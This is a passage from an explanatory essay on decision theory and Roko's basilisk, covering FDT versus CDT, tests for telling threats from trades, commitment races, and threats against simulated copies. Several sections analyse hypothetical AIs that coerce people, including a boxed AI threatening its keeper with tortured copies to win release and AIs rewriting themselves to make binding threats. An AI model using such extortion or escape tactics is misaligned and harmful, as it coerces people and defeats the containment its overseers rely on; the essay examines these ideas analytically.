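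FDT recommends taking Left and burning to death. If the procedure outputs Left, the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and planted no bomb, so the person saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. MacAskill says this breaks a basic rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when someone knows for certain what each option will give them, they should take the best one.

Supporters reply that the example leaves out how the person got there. In the comments on MacAskill's post, Abram Demski, who works on these theories, argues that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it. That process determines the probability of each situation an agent might have faced, and a policy should do well across all of them. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) compares Bomb to ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100, but he loses out if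 the company refuses, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. A company that always refuses will almost never be attacked. If he attacks it by mistake, it loses its data, but the policy that led to this loss also prevented other attacks. The post concludes that critics are judging the one bad outcome while defenders are judging the whole policy, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle which is correct.

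MacAskill's predictor has no stake in what the person does, while the extortionist needs his victims to pay. Refusal therefore makes much more sense against the extortionist, and against the basilisk, which also needs its victims to comply.

The objection is also weaker against the basilisk than against mechanical blackmail, because no blackmail letter has arrived. People must decide whether to help while still very unsure that a punisher will ever exist, let alone follow through. Their position is closer to that of the company choosing a policy than that of the company that has already lost its data.

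There is more agreement about what kind of person to be. MacAskill suggests applying CDT to dispositions as well as acts, so that it can be right to become someone who refuses blackmail even though the act of refusing will be wrong if the threat ever comes. Schwarz points out that an agent can follow CDT and still refuse blackmail if it has enough pride or a vengeful streak. Such an agent would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than submit, so it refuses because it wants to, and blackmailers have reason to avoid it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* likewise argues that the logical theories are best understood as a general commitment, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. The post compares this to academic proposals such as Edward McClennen's "resolute choice", on which it is rational to carry out a plan even when doing so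 has become harmful. On all of these views, a person can gain by becoming someone who refuses before any threat arrives, so the dispute over whether refusing is rational matters mainly for someone who has not done this by the time a threat comes.

MacAskill's objection about prediction is harder to answer. If Scots tended to take one box in Newcomb's problem and English people tended to take two, a predictor could do fairly well by asking where people came from, and FDT would then recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. Similarly, a punisher might learn that readers of a certain blog usually gave in, and base its policy on that. A reader who privately resolved to refuse would not change the policy and might still be punished.

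MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator would not. Whether the two do the same calculation depends on what the minus sign means in that country. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to avoid the question. An agent following its version of FDT starts with the option that CDT recommends, then looks for processes that match its own decisions, as the calculators' answers match once the signs are translated. It acts on a match only if this would improve its expected result, after allowing for the chance that the match is not real. An agent can test whether a supposed predictor really tracks its decisions, for example by running randomised trials. Nobody can run trials on an AI that doesn't exist yet, so in the case of the basilisk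 the agent would usually fall back on CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT on the grounds that agents who follow it end up better off. Schwarz answers that this depends on the environment, since somebody might set out to punish people for following FDT. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) gives the example of a government that tortures everyone who accepts the theory. But a hostile government could do this to the followers of any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem, though they admit that they cannot define fairness precisely. An AI that punished people simply for being the sort who refuse blackmail would make the problem unfair, and committing to refuse would not help against it.

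Another of Schwarz's examples applies to the punisher's reasoning. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows they would make his life miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he values existing even if he is miserable. Under FDT, he should therefore have children. Schwarz finds this absurd, since the man already exists and his choice can't change that. The punisher is in a similar position when it spends resources on punishing people to raise the probability that it came to exist. Anyone who agrees with Schwarz about both cases will think it irrational to refuse once a threat has arrived, but also irrational for the AI to carry out the threat. A supporter of FDT has to explain why the theory would recommend refusing without also recommending punishment.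 The usual explanation is that punishing benefits the AI only if people give in.

### Telling a threat from a trade

In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky wrote that there was an obvious equilibrium in which "you engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". He expected that a better-developed version of TDT would allow a formal proof. The rule is meant to keep the benefits of cooperating with agents that can predict each other while removing the danger. LessWrong points out that the two are connected, because an agent that can commit itself to keeping a costly promise can also commit itself to carrying out a costly threat. The rule therefore needs a way to tell a threat from an offer. There are three plausible tests:

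- **No contact:** it is a threat if people who agree to it end up worse off than if the other party had never dealt with them.
- **Cost:** it is a threat if carrying out the bad outcome would cost the other party something.
- **Motive:** it is a threat if the other party makes it only because the target might give in.

Mechanical blackmail is a threat on all three. Three harder cases divide them.

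The first is Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard example in decision theory. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and can predict almost perfectly what they will do. He will take them to the city only if he expects them to pay him $1,000 once they get there.

The second is a letter about termites, which Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and may write to her asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she won't.

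The third is Roko's benevolent AI, which creates a wonderful future for most people but punishes donors who held back.

| | No contact | Cost | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver in the desert** | Trade | Trade | Threat |
| **Termite letter** | Threat | Not a threat | Unclear |
| **Roko's AI** | Depends on the comparison | Threat | Threat |

The motive test wrongly classifies the driver's offer as a threat. He makes it only because the hitchhiker might pay, but shopkeepers also offer goods only because customers might pay. A better test is whether the target would still face the harm if the other party were certain that the target would never give in. The hitchhiker would still be dying in the desert, so the driver is offering a trade. In mechanical blackmail, the program would not be running, so it is a threat.

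The revised test also shows that the letter in the termite case is not a threat, because whether the house has termites doesn't depend on how the homeowner would respond to the letter. She should still refuse, as CDT and FDT both recommend, because paying would gain her nothing. EDT recommends paying because, once the letter has arrived, her paying would be evidence that her house has no termites. A rule against giving in to blackmail doesn't need to cover this case, since refusing is the right choice even if it deters nobody.

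Roko's AI shows a weakness of the no-contact test, which doesn't specify what to compare the donor's situation with. A donor who gives everything and then lives in a wonderful future may be far better off than if nobody had ever built the AI, which would make the arrangement a trade. But the donor is worse off, by the amount of the donation, than if the same AI had no policy of punishment, which would make the arrangement a threat. Under the cost test it is a threat, but only just, since punishing people would use so little of a superintelligence's resources. If the AI enjoyed punishing people, the same demand would count as a trade.

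The revised motive test gives the most sensible answer. If the AI were certain that nobody would give in, it would have no reason to punish, so its policy is a threat. If it enjoyed punishing, it would punish people anyway, and refusing would not protect them. But the test works so well because it picks out exactly the harms that refusing prevents, which comes close to telling people to ignore the threats that will go away if ignored. To apply it, people also need to know what the AI would have done if it had expected them to refuse, and there is no accepted theory of such counterfactuals.

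Yudkowsky has suggested a more gradual response to unfair demands. Suppose he and another person must agree on how to split $10 or both get nothing. He thinks $5 each is fair, but the other person demands $6. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5 in 6, so that the other person gets just under $5 on average and gains nothing by demanding more. He would keep about $3.33 on average instead of the $4 he would get by always agreeing, but he would not have to decide exactly where a hard bargain becomes a threat. He would still need a view about what is fair. If the punisher offers people nothing except not to hurt them, its fair share is presumably zero, and they should never give in.

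### The missing equilibrium

According to LessWrong's wiki, nobody has formally defined a blackmail-free equilibrium. Nobody has also proved that the logical decision theories give in to blackmail, or worked out when they would. Yudkowsky's rule is therefore a conjecture. Proving it would require a definition that rules out outcomes where Bob threatens and Alice pays, but still allows deals that benefit both agents.

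*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) defines a "threat-free" Nash equilibrium, in which no player faces a threat at any point in the game. The definition is meant to exclude empty threats, which the threatener would have no reason to carry out. If Bob is blackmailing Alice and decides what to do only after she has refused, he will prefer to do nothing, so the definition rules out the outcome in which she pays. But his threat is no longer empty if he is bound to his policy, or if he follows a decision theory that makes him act as though he were. The definition then no longer rules out her paying, and these are the cases that make the basilisk worth discussing.

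Research on programs that can read each other's code comes closer to the situation of Alice and Bob. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can base its move on the other's code, and neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) includes a proof that any stable result in which each player takes a definite action is also a program equilibrium, because the players can submit programs that always take those actions. Both stable results in Alice and Bob's table are therefore program equilibria, including the one in which she pays, so letting the players read each other's code does not by itself get rid of blackmail.

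*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* lists later results of this kind, which show that programs can cooperate even if their code differs or their computing power is limited. But a program that cooperates reliably might still give in to threats. The post's own theory also leaves this unclear, because it says that an agent falls back on CDT when others try to extort it by predicting its actions, but a CDT agent pays in mechanical blackmail. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* leaves the question open too. It proposes committing to whatever it would have been good to commit to, and leaves what that includes to future research.

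## Threateners that commit first or ignore refusals

Committing to refuse protects Alice only if Bob adjusts his policy to her commitment. He could adopt a policy of punishing her even if she has bound herself to refuse, and then she would lose 1,000,000 when she could have paid 10. A LessWrong user illustrated the problem with a town where nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion. Every new mayor is hypnotized never to give in to blackmail, so blackmailers stop trying. On election night, the local crime boss sends the winner a film of himself being hypnotized to blackmail the new mayor even if the mayor has had the treatment. The mayor's best option is now to skip the treatment and pay.

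The philosopher Derek Parfit noticed the same gap in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One is firmly disposed to carry out his threats, and he forces the other to work for him by threatening to set off a bomb. The victim can free himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, but only because the bomber failed to threaten that he would disregard such a change.

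### The commitment race

In a commitment race, each side gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, stated the problem in general terms, though people had been thinking about it since at least 2009. One of his examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve or crash. Both drivers therefore want to do it first, and if they do it at the same moment, they crash.

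The argument applies to agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control whoever commits later. The agents would all do better if they all learned more before committing, but any agent that waits puts itself at a disadvantage.

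Alice has much more to lose in such a race than Bob does. Suppose each must decide whether to commit without knowing what the other has done. Bob risks 1 to gain 10, so committing to punish is a good bet for him unless he is more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure that Alice has already committed to refuse. Alice saves 10 by committing to refuse if Bob can still back down, but loses 1,000,000 if he has already committed, so it is a good bet for her only if the chance that he has committed is below 1 in 100,000.

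Someone worried about the basilisk is in a better position than Alice, because the AI may never exist. Let s be the chance that a punisher, if it exists and can punish, will punish refusers whatever they had committed to. The expected loss from refusing is then p × s × L, which is 100 × s in the running example, while the loss from helping is c = 10, so refusing is better as long as s is below 10%. The limit for prediction errors was also 10%, because the victim suffers the same punishment whether the punisher misjudged them or ignored their commitment.

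Kokotajlo expected commitment races to be more dangerous among AIs than among humans, because people can rarely make a lifelong commitment at will, whereas an AI could do so by changing its code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents able to make credible commitments may also be able to make credible threats. One objection is that an AI foolish enough to commit hastily would also fall for other silly arguments for acting before it is too late, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hoped so but did not want to count on it. He was also unsure whether commitment races were a big problem.

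### What "first" means when the parties never meet

Agents learn about each other at different points in their own reasoning, and one agent's commitment comes first if the other works out what it is before settling their own. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo explains that "first" doesn't refer to clock time. Someone alive today therefore can't beat an AI that has not been built just by committing at an earlier date.

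Bob can therefore commit before Alice even though he is born after her. He does so if she works out that he punishes refusal and then decides what to do. Alice commits first if she decides to refuse without considering what he might threaten, and he works this out before choosing his policy.

Stuart Armstrong's post of March 2010, *The Blackmail Equation*, shows how much depends on this. It presents a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had described at a workshop. A baron can reveal his affair with a countess, which would cost each of them 100, or she can pay him 10 to keep quiet. The baron considers four policies, assuming that the countess will know which one he has chosen and make the best of it:

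| Baron's policy | Countess's best response | Baron gets | Countess gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she pays | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | Refuse | −100 | −100 |
| Keep quiet whatever she does | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she refuses | Pay | +10 | −10 |

He chooses the last policy, and she pays. Yudkowsky calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The baron accounts for her response when choosing his policy, while she treats that policy as a fact she cannot influence. They cannot both be in this position. If the countess were in it, she would see that the baron keeps quiet when he is sure she will refuse, so she would choose to refuse and both would get 0.

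The baron has to act after the countess so that his action can depend on whether she paid. A punisher that acts decades after its targets easily meets this condition, but it is much less clear whether those targets would treat its policy as fixed.

In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader wrote that whoever precommits first wins. Another answered that there is no "first", because an agent's source code already determines what it will do in every situation, and announcing a commitment only reveals this. On that view, what matters is which agent's design makes its policy depend on the other's. Formal models usually avoid the question by stipulating an order. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) includes a game where one player threatens to play left unless another commits to playing right. A third player can nullify the threat by committing before both of them.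 But the rules of that game set the order of commitments, and no such rules exist for a person and a future AI.

A LessWrong commenter who wanted to rescue Roko's argument argued that the AI can effectively commit first as long as it does so before learning what people decided, even if they decided earlier. An AI built in 2060, for example, could bind itself to punish refusers before searching any records to learn who they were. It would do worse if people had refused, but it might do better on average across all the possibilities it had not yet ruled out.

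Ignorance alone does not give the AI a reason to commit. A CDT agent still gains nothing by committing, and an agent that reasons acausally gains only if people's choices depended on its policy. The AI would also struggle to stay ignorant, because an AI trained on human writing would probably know how people had responded to Roko's argument before it could bind itself to anything. If it already knew that almost nobody had helped, it would be like someone facing Newcomb's problem with the box already open.

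The AI's greater intelligence may be a disadvantage here. It might be able to predict a person in detail, but the person can't do the same to it, and so can't adapt to its actual policy. This means the AI has to take the person's response as given and choose the best policy against it, so the person's policy comes first. The commenter accepted part of this, agreeing that someone would escape if they could commit to refusing before analysing the AI's policy, or if they couldn't or wouldn't follow the argument to its conclusion. A frightened reader who has followed the argument that far has lost some of this protection, but is still responding only to a guess about the AI.

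### Yudkowsky's answer to unfair demands

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents who will "in some sense, act like idiots" when they meet someone who appears committed. *Roko's basilisk* quotes this comment and notes that he was discussing commitment races in general, not the basilisk.

His answer is the rule for splitting $10 described above, in which he meets a demand for $6 by agreeing with slightly less than 5/6 probability. This setting is known as the ultimatum game: one player makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The rule extends to larger demands. If $5 is fair and the other player demands d dollars, the responder agrees with a probability slightly below 5/d:

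| Demand | Chance of agreeing, just under | Demander's average, just under | Responder's average, about | Responder's share if they always agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83.3% | $5 | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $5 | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5 | $0.56 | $1 |

The demander can't do better on average than by asking for $5. Committing early doesn't help, because the responder's chance of agreeing depends on the size of the demand, not on when or how firmly the demander committed to it. A demander who has given up the ability to ask for less than $6 still averages just under $5. The responder also does better than someone who refuses every unfair demand and gets nothing.

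In the discussion that followed, another participant objected that the demander can adopt the same kind of rule. Yudkowsky's rule is supposed to teach the demander to ask for $5, but the demander might penalise anyone who thinks $5 is fair, to teach them that $6 is. Suppose the demander sincerely believes that they deserve $6 and the responder deserves $4. If the responder proposes $5 each, the demander would agree with slightly less than 4/5 probability, so that the responder averages just under $4. Each player then has a reason to give up their own standard of fairness and an equally good reason to wait for the other to do so.

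The rule limits the damage from their disagreement but doesn't settle which of them is right. If both stick to their standards, a demand for $6 destroys about a sixth of the money on average, and a proposal of $5 each destroys about a fifth. In Kokotajlo's examples, a clash between rigid commitments can destroy everything. Yudkowsky was more severe toward agents that threaten to bring about the opposite of what their victims want.

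### The same rule against threats

A person facing a threat can also give in just rarely enough to make threatening unprofitable. The derivation that follows is an original extension of Yudkowsky's rule, not part of his comment. Let D be what the threatener gains if the target yields, k the cost to the threatener of follow-through after a refusal, and y the chance that the target yields. The threatener's average gain from making the threat is

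y × D − (1 − y) × k

This is zero or less when

y ≤ k/(D + k)

If D = 1,000 and k = 100, the limit is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The threatener gains an average of 100 − 90 = 10 from a target who yields 10% of the time, but loses an average of 91 − 90 = 1 if the target yields 9% of the time.

Yudkowsky's own figure is a special case. A player who demands $6 instead of a fair $5 stands to gain $1 and to lose the $5 they would otherwise have had, so the limit is 5/(1 + 5), or 5/6. The formula gives very different limits for the other examples:

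| Case | D | k | Highest safe chance of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Demand for $6 out of $10 | $1 | $5 | 83.3% |
| Bob's threat to Alice | 10 | 1 | 9.1% |
| A punisher | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

The last row uses the earlier example of an AI that gains 10,000 on average if everyone yields. It loses 1,000 by punishing everyone who refuses, but only if it exists. If nobody helps, it has a 10% chance of existing, so the expected loss is 100. For this AI, y can also stand for the share of people who yield, because a policy for a whole population depends on the average.

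A target of mechanical blackmail can give in almost every time. Someone who pays just under 99.9% of the time loses about $2,000 on average per threat, compared with $1,000,000 if they always refuse, and the blackmailer still gains nothing by threatening them. A target of the basilisk can almost never give in under the same rule. Helping 1% of the time instead of never would reduce their expected punishment by only 1%, so for practical purposes following the rule means refusing.

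Even a 1% chance of yielding could be a mistake, because the rule assumes that the threatener can predict how likely the target is to yield, but not what they will do on a particular occasion. Suppose someone decides by rolling a die, and an AI can predict how it will land. The AI could then threaten the person only when they will yield, gaining D each time and never losing k. The only safe chance of yielding to such a predictor is zero. People also can't calculate the limit for a real superintelligence, because they don't know D or k.

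### Punishers that refusal cannot deter

The limit k/(D + k) falls towards zero as the AI loses less by punishing people. If the AI in the table lost 1 instead of 1,000 by punishing everyone who refused, it would gain from its policy if more than about 1 person in 100,000 gave in. If it lost nothing, it would gain even if only one person gave in. Anyone who refused would then be safe only if the AI set its policy for each person separately.

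An AI that valued punishment for its own sake would be harder still to deter. Its k would be negative, because it would gain from punishing each refusal. If k = −100 and D = 1,000, it gains 1,000 when the target yields and 100 when they don't, so no policy of refusing could make the threat unprofitable. A person should treat such an AI as they would a natural hazard, and compare the burden of avoiding it with the risk. If 1 in 1,000 capable punishers were of this kind and no others would punish a refuser, s would be 0.001. The expected loss from refusing would then be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, far less than the loss of 10 from helping. But if L were a billion instead of a million, the expected loss from refusing would be 100, which would favour helping. The person would also need some assurance that an AI that valued punishment would spare those who helped it.

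A threatener could exploit this exception by rewriting itself to enjoy punishment, so that people stop treating its demands as threats. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* proposed that the countess should give in only to blackmailers who would blackmail her even if she were certain to refuse, and only if nobody deliberately made them that way. If everyone followed this rule, a threatener would gain nothing by changing its own tastes. But to apply it, the countess must know how the blackmailer came to be as he is, and nobody can know this about an AI that doesn't exist. An AI might come to enjoy punishment through an accident of training, or because an earlier version expected people to yield, and its behaviour would look the same either way.

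Finally, each side may commit without knowing that the other has, and then the threatener carries out the threat although neither side wanted that. At the end of Parfit's story, the bomber forgets for a moment that his victim now ignores threats, demands a coconut, and blows them both up when the victim refuses. Kokotajlo gives an example with two AIs that each rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely but define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

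These can conflict, for example, when two AIs have 10 units to share and the second has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, which is 6.67 for the first and 3.33 for the second. If the first AI insists on 6.67 and the second on 5, their claims total 11.67 units, and each regards the other as a bully. In Kokotajlo's example, the two AIs meet years later and end up in all-out war.

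Conditional commitments can prevent some of these clashes. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes earlier work in which two players in a prisoner's dilemma each commit to cooperating if the other makes the same commitment, which makes cooperation stable. But the players have to reveal their commitments or their source code to each other. A person today can't inspect a future AI's code, so they can't make their refusal conditional on what the AI has committed to.

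A superintelligence could avoid a clash by predicting what people would do before it committed itself, and it would have every reason to do so if punishing them might gain it nothing. An AI that commits early in its development, when it knows much less, is a greater danger. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit before others do could push AIs into committing too early. An AI might wrongly assume that people would yield, bind itself to punish those who refused, and be unable to undo the commitment when it learned otherwise. Refusing could not have deterred that AI, because it fixed its policy before working out what people would do.

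## Threats against simulated copies

The AI may arrive after its targets have died, so in many versions of the basilisk it punishes simulations of them, which are computer models detailed enough to think and feel as those people did. A living person might fear this because they believe that a copy's suffering counts as their own, so that torturing a copy in the next century would mean torturing them. Or they might suspect that they already are the copy, in which case the punishment could be minutes away. A person can accept either claim and reject the other.

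### A boxed AI and its keeper

Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *The AI in a box boxes you* uses both claims. In it, a man named Dave is guarding a superintelligent AI that can only exchange text with him through a crude terminal. The AI has failed to persuade him to release it, and he is about to leave. It tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each of them for a thousand subjective years.

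Dave can ignore this threat if he doesn't care about copies. The AI therefore adds that it will start every copy in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, replay his experiences since then, and torture only the copies that decide not to release it. It ends by asking, "How certain are you, Dave, that you're really outside the box right now?" Armstrong offers no solution. In a later edit, he asks readers to suppose they know from the AI's design that it is trustworthy, so Dave can't dismiss the threat as a bluff.

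Armstrong cannot have written his post as a reply to Roko's basilisk, although Wikipedia cites it among thought experiments meant to counter the basilisk. LessWrong's listing of posts on *AI Boxing Containment* dates it to 2 February 2010, more than five months before Roko posted. Armstrong's post also describes a threat but no defence.

### The chance of being a copy

Philosophers were discussing this kind of threat before LessWrong existed. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga imagines that Dr. Evil plans to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, writes to tell him that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well; otherwise, it will torture him. Dr. Evil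 doesn't care what happens to duplicates, but Elga concludes that he should surrender because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate.

Elga's reasoning rests on a principle of indifference. If someone is sure that several people in their world are in states they could not tell apart from their own, they should think it equally likely that they are any one of those people. With one original and N copies, the chance of being a copy is N/(N + 1):

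| Copies (N) | Chance of being a copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 3,000,000 | 99.99997% |

To defend the equal split, Elga imagines researchers who duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. They wake only Al if it lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes should still give heads a 10% chance, because somebody was going to wake in that state either way. Only an equal split gives this answer. If the person who woke had been 90% inclined to think he was Al, "heads and I am Al" (0.1 × 0.9) and "tails and I am the duplicate" (0.9 × 0.1) would each have a probability of 0.09, so he would have to give heads a 50% chance. A critic could accept the 50% figure, on the grounds that Al's waking up is good evidence of heads.

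Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that such principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A gambler at a roulette wheel knows the odds, but Dr. Evil may have no basis for any definite probability. This is a good reason to distrust the exact numbers in the table, but it doesn't restore Dr. Evil's certainty that he is the original. With torture at stake, a small doubt might make him surrender.

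Elga limits the principle to people who are sure that the copies exist. He calls it absurd to think that everyone should give equal weight to being a brain in a vat in some merely possible world. Dr. Evil receives a truthful message and Dave has the word of a trustworthy AI, but a reader of Roko's post has no such evidence. If r is the probability that an AI has made copies of the reader, the chance of being one is r × N/(N + 1), which never exceeds r. If r is as high as p in the running example, the expected loss from refusing is at most 100, which is the expected loss when the AI punishes people directly. Someone who cares only about themselves therefore has little more to fear from a million copies than from ten.

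### Deciding for oneself or for all the copies

Suppose Dave believes the AI, and there are nine copies. A copy that refuses loses 1,000,000, while the original loses 3,000,000 if he releases the AI. If Dave treats everything except his present act as settled, his prospects are these:

| | If he is a copy (90%) | If he is the original (10%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **He refuses** | 1,000,000 | 0 | 900,000 |
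| **He releases the AI** | 0 | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

Dave does better by giving in, and this holds whenever N × L is greater than the original's loss from releasing the AI. With 3 million copies, he should give in even if that loss were almost a million times larger.

But Dave and his copies think the same thoughts, so they all make the same decision. If the copies play safe and press the release button, so does the original. They should therefore compare policies that all of them would follow. If their policy is to release the AI, the original loses 3,000,000. If it is to refuse, and the AI foresees this, he loses nothing because the AI never makes the copies, as in mechanical blackmail.

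Policy reasoning favours refusal here only because the policy affects whether the AI tortures anyone. If the AI were going to torture copies that refused whatever it foresaw, a policy of refusing would cost the nine copies 9,000,000 between them. Releasing the AI would cost only 3,000,000, so a Dave who gave all ten people equal weight should still give in. Let t be the chance that the AI tortures copies of someone it knows will refuse. Refusing is the better policy if

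t × N × L < loss from releasing the AI

With nine copies, t must be below one in three. With 3 million copies, it must be below one in a million.

The AI gains nothing by torturing the copies once Dave has refused, and he can switch it off before it starts. But a commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that the AI could still carry out the threat later if it escaped some other way, or similar AIs might do so for it, to help each other's threats succeed.

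Elga had misgivings about telling Dr. Evil to surrender. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and each due to be tortured if it surrendered. With 300 such brains and one duplicate, he would have a 300/302 chance (over 99%) of being one of the brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could answer with thousands of brains of its own, and he could answer with millions. Elga was uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth might depend on this "brain race". The 2007 blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* connected his argument with a proposal for deterring AIs, and suggested that Elga himself would not surrender if he were in Dr. Evil's place.

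### A version without blackmail

Refusing blackmail may not help someone who is already inside a punishing simulation. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a LessWrong post, describes a scenario in which people simply face a choice, with no blackmail or acausal deal involved. They must decide whether to do everything they can to create an observer who faces the same choice and will suffer a horrible fate for refusing. Anyone who refuses might be such an observer, created by somebody who agreed.

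The post argues that this is likely, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, which tells people to reason as if they were a random pick from all observers. If the world is as it appears, perhaps 1 person in 10,000 ever asks the question. If people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulations, almost every observer asks it. Finding oneself asking it therefore multiplies the odds of a universe full of such simulations by about 10,000. The effect depends on how likely that universe seemed beforehand:

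| Probability beforehand | Probability after asking the question |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% |

The author later doubted this step. On another view, exactly one observer is this particular person whether or not the universe is full of simulations, so asking the question is not evidence either way. The factor of 10,000 then becomes 1. The author also admits that the argument would support any hypothesis on which most observers share one's thoughts. It would equally support the hypothesis that the universe is full of people who will suffer for answering yes, so it cannot show which answer is safe.

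The post is right that this version drops some of Roko's premises. It doesn't require an AI that wants to exist sooner, or anyone to predict what a future AI will do. Inside the simulation, refusing causes the punishment, so even someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) could have a reason to answer yes. But the threat still requires somebody who can simulate conscious people, find out how they answered, and follow through. It also still requires people to respond by helping.

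The simulators in this version are not trying to secure their own existence, so they need a different motive from that of Roko's AI for running simulations. In the comments, the author suggests that they are also afraid. Each thinks it may be in a simulation and that its simulator will punish it for not running one. Any simulator that is not in a simulation has nothing to fear, but it doesn't know that.

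One commenter replied that an agent with this fear would focus on pleasing its own simulator, which probably wouldn't involve long-dead people who have no power. He allowed an exception for an agent that expected to be punished for not punishing. Another commenter thought human psychology could not process the threat and nobody had changed their investment in AI because of the basilisk. But he had met two people who hoped a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely.

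This fear can sustain itself only if enough people act on it. If everyone who considers the question answers no, nobody builds the simulations and nobody suffers. If everyone answers yes, each person loses c = 10 by helping, and the simulators have nobody to punish. Only someone who answers no when others answer yes risks losing 1,000,000. Someone who thinks others will reason the same way should therefore answer no, because everyone does better if all answer no than if all answer yes. Someone who thinks the others have already answered yes has reason to join them. This version doesn't need an acausal deal, but acausal reasoning still affects which answer is best.

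Uncertainty about being simulated could also give simulators good reason not to torture anyone. *Nick Bostrom on Technology* quotes a passage by Bostrom about civilizations that can't be sure they are at the "basement level", with nobody simulating them. Any of them might expect its simulators to reward or punish it on moral grounds, so even the basement civilization has a reason to behave ethically.

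*I Dream of AIXI*, another LessWrong post, argues that any sufficiently powerful intelligence will create many simulations whatever its goals, because simulation is central to how it thinks. This would explain why simulated people exist, but not why anyone would punish them for refusing to help an AI.

Some philosophers think there is a substantial chance that we are simulated. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) argues that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilizations hardly ever simulate their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom puts the probability that we are simulated at about 20%, and David Chalmers at about 25%.

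At 20%, helping would be worthwhile in the running example if more than 1 in 20,000 simulated people were in simulations that punished refusers and spared helpers, after subtracting those in simulations that did the reverse. This threshold is low, but nobody has evidence that the real figure is above it, or even above zero. Bostrom's argument concerns simulations of a civilization's history, and there is no obvious reason for these to single out people who refused to help an AI.

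### Is the copy the same person, and can it suffer?

A person who dies in 2060 will feel nothing if an AI tortures a copy of them in 2100. Those who think the copy's pain is still that person's reply that people replace most of their atoms during their lives, and that they remain the same person because of a pattern of information, which a copy shares. Critics answer that people care about their future selves because they expect to have their future selves' experiences, and a living person doesn't expect to have the experiences of a copy running elsewhere.

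In *The non-painless upload*, a forum discussion, one participant challenges another's view with a story about a man and his copy. Someone turns the copy into "orgasmium", matter that feels nothing but pleasure, or tortures it for a thousand years. The questioner asks whether, on the other's view, the man has lost something without knowing it. He also asks whether the man would have lost nothing if someone had made the orgasmium from interstellar hydrogen without copying him. It seems strange that the copying should matter so much to the man when he notices no difference either way.

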